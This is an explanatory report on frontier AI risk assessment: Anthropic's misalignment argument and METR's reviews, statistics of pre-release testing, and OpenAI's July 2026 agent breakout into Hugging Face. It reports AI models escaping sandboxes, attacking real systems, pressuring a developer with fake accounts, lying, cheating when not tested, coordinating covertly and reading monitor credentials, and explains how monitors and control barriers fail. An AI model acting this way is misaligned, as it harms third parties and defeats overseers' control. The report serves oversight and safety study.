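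This argument doesn't apply when one attempt is enough. Sending a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) to an outside computer might need to succeed only once, and the same monitor would then have a 30% chance of catching it. In a pilot report on earlier models, Anthropic (2025) similarly conceded that its evidence gave strong reassurance about long, careful plots but less about harm from one-off actions.

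The visibility stage also has a weakness, because monitors can't catch anything where they haven't been installed. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, lists a disclosed instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

### Adding up the remaining risk

Anthropic divides misalignment into the kind it already knows about and two kinds it might have missed. One of these is pervasive, meaning that it would appear across a wide range of tasks. The other is context-dependent and would appear only in particular situations. For each kind, the remaining risk is roughly a product:

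remaining risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause if nothing stopped it × chance that the barriers fail

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Harm if nothing stops it | Would the barriers stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | Not rated | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Less certain than for the pervasive kind | Low once Anthropic allows for how unlikely it is | Likely |

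Anthropic also argues separately that little risk comes from routes outside its list or from people who deliberately build misalignment into a model. It rates the overall risk as "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to the recent security incidents. The February rating did not account for one of the four break-ins, which had happened in January without anyone at Anthropic noticing.

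As the table shows, the argument is weakest if severe, pervasive misalignment does exist, because Anthropic claims only that its barriers are "somewhat likely" to stop the harm in that case. Most of the reassurance comes from the judgement that such misalignment isn't there.

That judgement depends on what Anthropic calls Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the checks the company uses to evaluate and control them. A long record without signs of sabotage is good evidence that there was none only if a model lacks these capabilities, because a model that has them could carry out sabotage and leave the same clean record. Anthropic lists this possibility first among the chapter's limitations.

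### When barriers fail together

Claim 1 matters so much because several barriers depend on it. Multiplying failure rates gives the right answer only if the barriers are independent, meaning that one failing doesn't make another more likely to fail.

Suppose models make 1,000 attempts to slip a hidden flaw into code, and code review and monitoring each miss 100 of them, or 1 in 10. If the failures are independent, monitoring misses a tenth of the 100 flaws that got past review, so 10 of the 1,000 flaws, or 1 in 100, get past both.

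Now suppose 50 of the flaws are so well disguised that no check would catch them, so review and monitoring both miss them. Of the remaining 950, each misses another 50 by chance, and both miss about three of the same ones. Each barrier still fails 1 time in 10, so testing them separately would give the same results as before. But about 53 flaws now get through both, more than five times as many.

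| Flaws that get through, out of 1,000 | Independent failures | Half of each barrier's failures have a shared cause | All failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One barrier | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two barriers | 10 | 53 | 100 |
| Three barriers | 1 | 50 | 100 |

A third barrier adds almost no protection if it has the same weakness as the first two. The argument that repeated attempts are easier to catch has the same problem, because a monitor that can't recognise one kind of sabotage is no more likely to catch it in ten attempts than in one.

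Training can also weaken testing and monitoring at the same time. According to Mowshowitz, the August report also disclosed that Anthropic had exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure during training. A model under such pressure may learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable, whatever it goes on to do. The testers who assess the model and the monitors that check its records would then both lose some of their best evidence.

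The four break-ins show barriers failing together in practice. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The test environment should have contained the model, and the model's own restraint should have stopped it from attacking real systems. The faulty setup weakened both barriers, since a model that believes its targets are simulated has less reason to hold back. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes Anthropic's account of one case, in which Mythos 5 recognised that its next step would be a real attack if the environment were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

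Detection was also slow. According to the letter, Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the January break-in in that set only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. These transcripts came mostly from tests and training, so the delay is only indirect evidence of how well Anthropic monitors everyday work.

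### What METR accepted and rejected

In its 2025 pilot, Anthropic asked how much reassurance on each route came from the limits of a model's capabilities, from its inclinations, from detection and response, and from other factors. In METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues accepted that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to alignment training and safeguards. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

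For the chain above, this means relying mostly on the models being unable, as yet, to write and hide a flaw well enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on the reviewers and monitors. That reassurance weakens with each more capable model, and Anthropic describes Model 2 as a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered another chapter of the same report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated R&D.

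In May, METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed verdict on the February report's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6. The reviewers criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". They would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report alone, but they accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

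In both cases Anthropic's conclusion may well have been correct, but its argument didn't establish it. This matters more for the next report, because a company that reaches the right answer with a weak method may not notice when the answer changes. METR's doubt about detecting a higher risk is therefore its most serious criticism. In Anthropic's defence, "confidently ruling out" misalignment is a higher standard than the company set itself. It rated the risk low rather than absent, and published a list of ways it might be wrong.

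### What METR could see

In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Two earlier reviews drew on more evidence, although they covered less capable models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts, other internal material, written answers and interviews with staff. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that the public version lacked, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

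Even so, the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring, one of the main barriers, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's work on this chapter falls short of grade 3 on the four-grade verification scale, in which an outsider tests the control. The reviewers examined Anthropic's account of its barriers but didn't plant a flaw in the company's code to see whether anyone would notice.

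Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. It sent comments before publication, and METR made minor changes to wording and clarity but kept its conclusions. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see that material and publish their reasoned conclusions instead. It also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

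METR can get more access without the public seeing more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and publish a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Outsiders therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

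### Numbers from nuclear power and aviation

Anthropic and METR both express risk in words, whereas engineers in nuclear power and aviation use numbers wherever they can. In a probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor, analysts start with an event such as a burst pipe, then draw two branches for each safety system, one where it works and one where it fails. They estimate failure rates from records of pumps, valves and generators, multiply the probabilities along each path, and add up the results for the paths that end in core damage. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first assessment of this kind for whole plants. For large airliners, the usual target for a catastrophic failure is a probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour.

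Both industries have learned not to assume that safeguards fail independently. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner broke apart in flight, and the fragments disabled all three of its hydraulic systems, which were meant to back each other up. Nuclear analysts now include shared causes in their calculations. If each of two barriers fails with probability Q, and a fraction β of those failures has a shared cause, the chance that both fail is about βQ + ((1 − β)Q)². With Q at 0.1 and β at 0.5, this gives 0.0525, close to the 53 in 1,000 above. With β at only 0.1, it gives 0.018, still nearly double the 0.01 for independent barriers.

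The main objection to using this method for frontier models is that the inputs would be guesses. Nuclear analysts can count how often a type of pump has failed to start, but there is no comparably large record of AI models trying to sabotage their developers. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Developers replace their models every few months, so failure rates from old ones may not carry over. An estimated 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe would look like a measurement and might persuade a board of directors to accept the risk.

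People who favour numerical estimates can reply that verbal ratings rest on the same guesses but hide them. Anthropic and METR agree that the risk was low, but one might mean 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000. Without at least a range from each, readers can't tell whether they really agree.

Testers can also measure some links. If they plant 200 acts of sabotage and the monitor catches every one, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1.5% of similar acts. That estimate doesn't cover other kinds of sabotage, and a capable model might try one the testers never thought of.

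The Reactor Safety Study shows that such an exercise can be more useful for ranking dangers than for estimating total risk. An expert panel concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. But it had also identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as major sources of danger, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 involved both.

A developer could use numbers in the same way, with measured rates for the barriers it can test and wide ranges for everything else, without putting much trust in the total. Suppose a model with strong covert capabilities would get past every barrier. Raising the estimated chance of such capabilities from 1% to 10% would then make that part of the remaining risk ten times larger, however good the code review is. On those assumptions, Anthropic would gain more from testing Claim 1 than from adding another reviewer.

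## Adversarial testing: trials of frontier models before release

Before a company releases a frontier model, its own staff and outside testers try to make the model do the harmful things listed in its threat model. Their results can stop a release, as in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in safety tests. A good result is harder to interpret than a bad one, because testers can rarely run enough trials to rule out a rare failure, and because recent models often suspect they are being tested and so may behave differently than in ordinary use.

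### Misuse and misbehaviour

Some trials measure resistance to misuse. The tester poses as a customer who wants help with something harmful and records how much skill and time it takes to get past the safeguards. Other trials measure how a model behaves when it works on its own. The tester gives it an ordinary task, such as fixing a program, in a setting where it could cheat, lie or exceed its permissions.

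A model can do well in one kind of trial and badly in the other. For example, a model that refuses every request for help with a cyberattack might still use a colleague's password to finish a job on time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for the model that preceded GPT-6.1 Astra, covers both kinds. One chapter deals with prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safety rules. Another covers tests of the model's conduct, including whether it respects warnings, leaves a honeypot (a planted temptation) alone while working on a hard problem, and is honest with users when its search tool is broken.

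AISI considers tests of conduct much harder to design than tests of ability, because they must establish "whether models actually will misbehave when they have opportunities to do so". In a misuse trial, the tester usually knows when an attack has worked because the model gives the forbidden answer, but when a model leaves a honeypot alone, the tester can't be sure whether it is trustworthy or recognised the test.

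### From scope to release

Suppose a developer is about to release a coding agent, and its threat model includes the agent getting stuck and using a password it has found but has no permission to use. The testers measure the share of tasks in which the agent does this. Before the first run, they should also write down what share would delay the release.

Next they settle access and time. Testers need a safeguard switched on to test it, but switched off to measure the worst a model can do. For its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) used Anthropic's programming interface, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Its observations date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic released the model, and concern a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early", so customers may have received a somewhat different version. METR did the work unpaid,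 and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the evaluation before METR signed off on it.

Next, the testers of the coding agent might write 300 tasks that each leave a password within reach. They would run some tasks several times because the results can vary.

Scoring takes judgement. Testers must decide, for example, whether an agent that opens the password file but doesn't use the password has failed. People can read 300 records, but for 30,000 they need software, which makes mistakes. AISI built a monitor to find cheating in its capability tests, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and checked it against cases staff had found by hand. The monitor can still miss some, so AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. Cheating also makes test scores unreliable, since a model that finds the answer key hasn't shown that it can solve the problem. In one case, AISI had accidentally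 set up a cyber test that no model could solve. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert.

If the coding agent uses the password in 12 of the 300 tasks, or 4%, the engineers can retrain it or move passwords out of its reach. Moving the passwords is the stronger fix because it doesn't depend on changing the agent's behaviour. The engineers need to retest the agent on new tasks as well as the old ones, because retraining may only have taught it to recognise the original 300. Someone then compares the new result with the limit set at the start and decides whether to release the agent.

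### Expert hours to defeat safeguards

The UK's AISI runs one of the longest series of misuse trials. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. In every system it tested, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides the safeguards across a range of harmful requests. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time its experts needed to find one rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours.

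This is real progress. A customer acting on impulse will give up long before then, and an attacker less skilled than AISI's experts will need more time or may never succeed. If the company is monitoring for attackers, hours of failed attempts also give it a chance to notice one and close the account.

But for an organised group, several hours is less than a day's work, and once someone has found a universal jailbreak, others can reuse it in minutes. AISI also finds the required time rising only for certain models and categories of request. An attacker can choose the weakest model that is capable enough, so if one company's safeguards take seven hours to defeat and an equally capable rival's take ten minutes, the attacker needs only ten minutes.

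These trials reach grade 3 on the verification scale. AISI also works with the developers to repair what it finds.

### Two trials of Claude Mythos

AISI also obtained one of the clearest results on model conduct unintentionally, while testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. It used a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, as was then standard in AISI's cyber tests, and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In one of these runs, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according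 to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Nine out of 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%. If the true rate was 21%, a team that stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

The incident also shows that a trial can do harm. OpenAI disclosed an escape from one of its tests in the same month. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes three changes AISI made before resuming: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of test design. By 1 October, AISI could restart most of its testing.

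Anthropic tested a related tendency on purpose. Its researchers put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the results:

| Model | Share of scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
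|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is too large to be chance in any trial of reasonable size. The precision of the 3.1% figure depends on the number of scenarios. Three failures in 97 would be compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 9%, while 31 in 1,000 would narrow the range to about 2% to 4%. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 means very little, because reliably detecting such a small difference would take more than 100,000 scenarios for each model.

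Even 3.1% is high for a model that works all day, because an agent that did 1,000 such tasks would break out of its limits about 31 times. The rate in ordinary work is presumably lower, since the researchers had weakened the sandbox to make breaking out easy. But real sandboxes have flaws too. Anthropic disclosed that an outside partner had seen the intermediate version, Mythos 5.1, exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files it shouldn't have reached. The company rated the incident low severity.

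### How much a clean result proves

A trial with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If a model fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

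If a model passes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A model that fails 1 time in 100 would pass all 300 about 5% of the time.

| Clean trials | Failure rate that remains possible | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses, testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 47,000 trials. Computers can run that many short tests overnight, but a person who spent five minutes reading each of 30,000 records would need 2,500 hours. Automated scoring weakens the result. If the software catches only 80% of failures, 30,000 trials with no detected failures show that the failure rate is below 1 in 8,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

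The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and trials of models often aren't. Suppose the 300 trials consist of ten tasks run 30 times each. If the model always responds the same way to a given task, the testers have only ten independent observations, and a failure rate of up to 26% remains possible. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same task reduces the 300 trials to the equivalent of about 77 and raises the bound to nearly 4%. Running 300 different tasks therefore gives stronger evidence than repeating ten.

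### Attackers who learn

Attackers who adapt violate the independence assumption more severely. A human attacker chooses each attempt based on the result of the last one, whereas the formula treats every attempt as a random draw with a fixed chance of success.

If a safeguard fails on 1 in 10,000 wordings of a harmful request, testers who try 300 wordings at random have a 97% chance of missing the flaw. An attacker who learns a little from every refusal might find it in an afternoon. The attacker and anyone who gets a copy of the wording can then reuse it, which raises the failure rate for them from 0.01% to almost 100% even though the safeguard hasn't changed.

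For misuse, then, the effort needed for the first success is a better measure than the share of attempts that succeed, so AISI's use of expert hours makes sense. This measure also has statistical limits. If a team finds no jailbreak in 40 hours, and its chance of success was the same in every hour, the average time to find one could still be as short as 13 hours, at 95% confidence. A team that improves as it goes might have succeeded in hour 41. The figure also applies only to people with that team's skill, using the methods known at the time.

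This problem can also affect tests of a model's own conduct, even though they involve no attacker. A model disposed to misbehave could, like an attacker, do so selectively, and would behave well in situations that looked like tests.

### Models that suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and can suspect a test yet behave exactly as it would otherwise. Under Anthropic's written guidance, Claude may say that it suspects a test but should act as though the consequences may be real.

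Anthropic tried to measure how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2 reached that level, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic hardly estimates how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

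An outside experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), gives a rough idea of how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. It tested Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. In one honeypot, a test setting with an obvious opportunity to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark cut the rate to 7%, but the same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little in most of the other honeypots, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. Its low cheating rates may therefore come more from recognising honeypots than from honesty.

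As a rough example, suppose a model cheats 34% of the time in ordinary work but only 7% of the time when it believes it is being tested, and that it recognises 96% of tests. Testers would measure a cheating rate of about 8%, less than a quarter of the rate in ordinary work. Running 30,000 trials would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 34%.

The bias can also run the other way, because a model that thinks nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt AISI's July test as a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important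 evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since Mythos 5 made the same mistake when the developer was real.

These effects make the improvement from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test hard to interpret. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models behaved better in follow-up tests because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Both explanations could be partly true, and the percentages alone aren't enough to distinguish between them.

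AISI gave a similar warning about a good result earlier in the year. In simulated research work, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But AISI had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and it couldn't rule out that the models had behaved differently because they were aware of the test. It also found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage that had already begun at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6, a difference that a test for spontaneous sabotage alone would have missed.

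Testers have several partial remedies. They can run the same task with and without a hint that it is a test, as in the Fable 5.2 experiment, and report the difference. They can read the model's reasoning and internal activity for signs of suspicion, though a model may not write down everything that affects its choices. They can also make tests more realistic. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes how OpenAI forecast misbehaviour using a simulation based on real coding work that its staff give to its models. Such tasks are harder to recognise as tests, but a model may still notice if a file is missing or a website never responds.

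### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

A trial works as a gate only if a bad result can stop a release. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It expected the model to improve greatly on GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the reasons were that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

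OpenAI treated these failures of conduct differently from a dangerous ability. Earlier that month, it had released GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards even though the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains. Safeguards against misuse are a reasonable response to a customer with bad intentions, but they do less to protect an honest customer whose agent lies about its work.

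The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes make a real commercial sacrifice because of a test. OpenAI gave up a launch that was only weeks away, in a competitive market. The delay probably hurt the company less than it seemed to in September, because a new model followed fairly soon. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which includes a section on deception, was published on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. Keeping a model from customers doesn't by itself keep it from the company's own staff, so OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* places alignment tests at the stage of internal use, before any release to customers.

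OpenAI itself decided that the result was bad enough, and an outsider can't tell from the phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar was. Anthropic's decisions raise the same question of where the bar is. In one of its biology trials, expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on a problem involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, though no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but asked what higher number would have crossed it. He argues that such assessments come down to impressions formed after gathering a lot of data, but that most of the resulting decisions are good.

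A limit set in advance, as the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, would make it harder for a company to explain away a bad result close to launch. But a fixed limit covers only what somebody thought to measure. A model could stay under the limit for deception and still do something alarming that no test had counted, so the company would still need people with the authority to refuse release. It could combine fixed limits that nobody may relax during a launch with a safety team that may block a release for other reasons.

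Outsiders currently have little part in release decisions. METR and AISI report what they find, and the developer decides. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. The public therefore might not hear about the next model that fails, and is even less likely to hear about one that narrowly passes.

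## Continuous monitoring: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

A model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, so monitoring has to start before release. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. The isolation around the test failed, and agents reached the internet, where they broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold in a more restricted form, also took part.

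An OpenAI team saw agents behaving strangely in late May. The company briefly interrupted the tests in early July after a server failure, but didn't begin the lasting shutdown until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had itself ended the break-in.

### Eight weeks of signs

| Date (2026) | Sign | Who or what picked it up | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents meant to work separately were leaving each other messages on an internal server, and some had reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team | Nothing that stopped the activity |
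| 27 June | A scan of the internal network | OpenAI's security monitoring tool | Responders traced it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The internal server failed under the agents' traffic | OpenAI's monitoring systems | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, and rebuilt the server; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | The break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | It cut off the agents' network access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
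| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI's security monitoring tool | Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI's responders | The two companies worked out that they were investigating the same incident |

The lasting shutdown began 54 days after the first sighting and 22 days after the June alert. OpenAI identified its own models as the source about nine days after they first extracted data from a Hugging Face server.

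In June, the tool detected the scan, and responders correctly traced it to agents that were using the internal server to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff still let the test continue. OpenAI's report doesn't explain why, but one plausible reason is that in most companies, an analyst who traces a suspicious scan to an authorised security test can close the alert. Here the agents taking the test were the danger, so tracing the scan to the test was a reason to raise the alarm.

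In July, responders treated the server failure as an ordinary security incident. They revoked credentials, blocked the route they had found and tightened access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the technical report, acknowledges that the leaders handling the incident didn't understand the significance of the messages, which a different team had seen in May. Rebuilding the server incidentally erased the messages, but agents found another way to communicate within a day of the tests resuming.

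Jake Williams, a security practitioner quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), calls it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI knew agents were exploiting this server and still didn't add monitoring to detect the next attempt. OpenAI did try to prevent a repeat, but Williams's criticism seems fair, because engineers can't be sure that a repair has closed every route, and monitoring one server that agents have already attacked takes little effort.

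### How Hugging Face noticed, and how OpenAI found out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a language model that sorts through the company's security data. Several signals together revealed the intrusion. At that point Hugging Face knew that autonomous agents were responsible, but not which model they ran on or who had started them.

Hugging Face's own detection was also slow. It published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised the priority of the alerts or put them together in time. Investigators recovered roughly 17,600 actions, of which 7,677 took place on 11 July, a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious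 one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, it contacted Hugging Face again to have the stolen credentials revoked. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then learned Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and a bill on emergency shutdown followed within days.

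The alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July concerned agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, as Sabin (2026) also reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. Such credentials should be stored where the monitored agents can't reach them, because an intruder might be able to use them to interfere with the monitor.

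Shutting down all work involving the research model's family took even longer. OpenAI had shut down all the work it knew of by 23 July, then found one more version in use and shut it down on 29 July.

### Safeguards that did not cover the test

OpenAI's products run with safeguards that this evaluation lacked. Classifiers block dangerous hacking requests, and a second model can review an agent's risky actions before they take effect. OpenAI later ran the second model on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

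OpenAI had turned off the classifiers deliberately, because a model that keeps getting blocked can't show how well it hacks. That is a good reason to remove safeguards that intervene, but not monitors that only read the records, since these don't affect the measured ability. OpenAI used such monitors to check models' written reasoning on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations.

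OpenAI says that if its current reasoning monitors had been running, they would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, since hundreds of agents were discussing the attack in writing. But OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident, using what it had learned about this behaviour. A detector usually does well on the case its engineers used to tune it, so the result doesn't show how well the monitors would catch a different kind of misbehaviour or how many false alarms they would raise in ordinary work. Staff may also not stop the agents when they are paged. In June they received a genuine alert and let the test run.

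### The parts of a monitoring system

Monitoring starts with complete logs. They should cover every place where agents run, including tests, and record which model took each action and in which session. Agents must not be able to alter the logs, which must also be readable. The agents at Hugging Face had encoded much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after decoding that traffic. OpenAI plans a common logging standard across its research systems, with extra sensors on individual machines.

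Detectors then search the logs. Some are fixed rules, such as an alert for any network scan, and others are models that read what an agent wrote and did. IANS recommends comparing records across sessions, because behaviour that looks innocent in one may look suspicious in several. For example, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, counts more than 70,000 messages and files from roughly 1,200 agents over about five days. That averages fewer than 60 per agent, which might not stand out in a long session, but the combined total should stand out on a server meant for installing software.

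An alert threshold determines which findings reach a person and how urgently. IANS advises companies to decide beforehand when an agent's unexpected behaviour counts as an incident, and to isolate the agent before investigating. OpenAI is now writing severity levels for behaviour such as attempts to bypass a security boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. With such a rule in June, the on-call staff wouldn't have had to judge from scratch whether a network scan by test agents was serious.

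Alerts need to go to a duty officer, a named person who is on call, including at weekends, and has the authority to stop the activity. OpenAI says it will specify who may pause a run and who may approve restarting it. The officer also needs tools that work in an emergency. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because it contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers, and advise other companies to have such a model ready.

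The officer also needs a time limit, which the EU AI Act's rules on monitoring after sale don't set. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a reasoning monitor finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes from being paged to show that the alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Under these limits, the 19 July alert would have required a pause by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets at 14:43.

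The rule also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue a test. In June, staff had confirmed that the scan was real but still had to decide whether it justified stopping a test. Under the new rule, a real alert in the top class requires a pause. The rule could still fail if staff label a genuine alert "false" because they think the behaviour is harmless, or if a serious event never gets into the top class. OpenAI is therefore working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers a page, and eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without anyone's approval.

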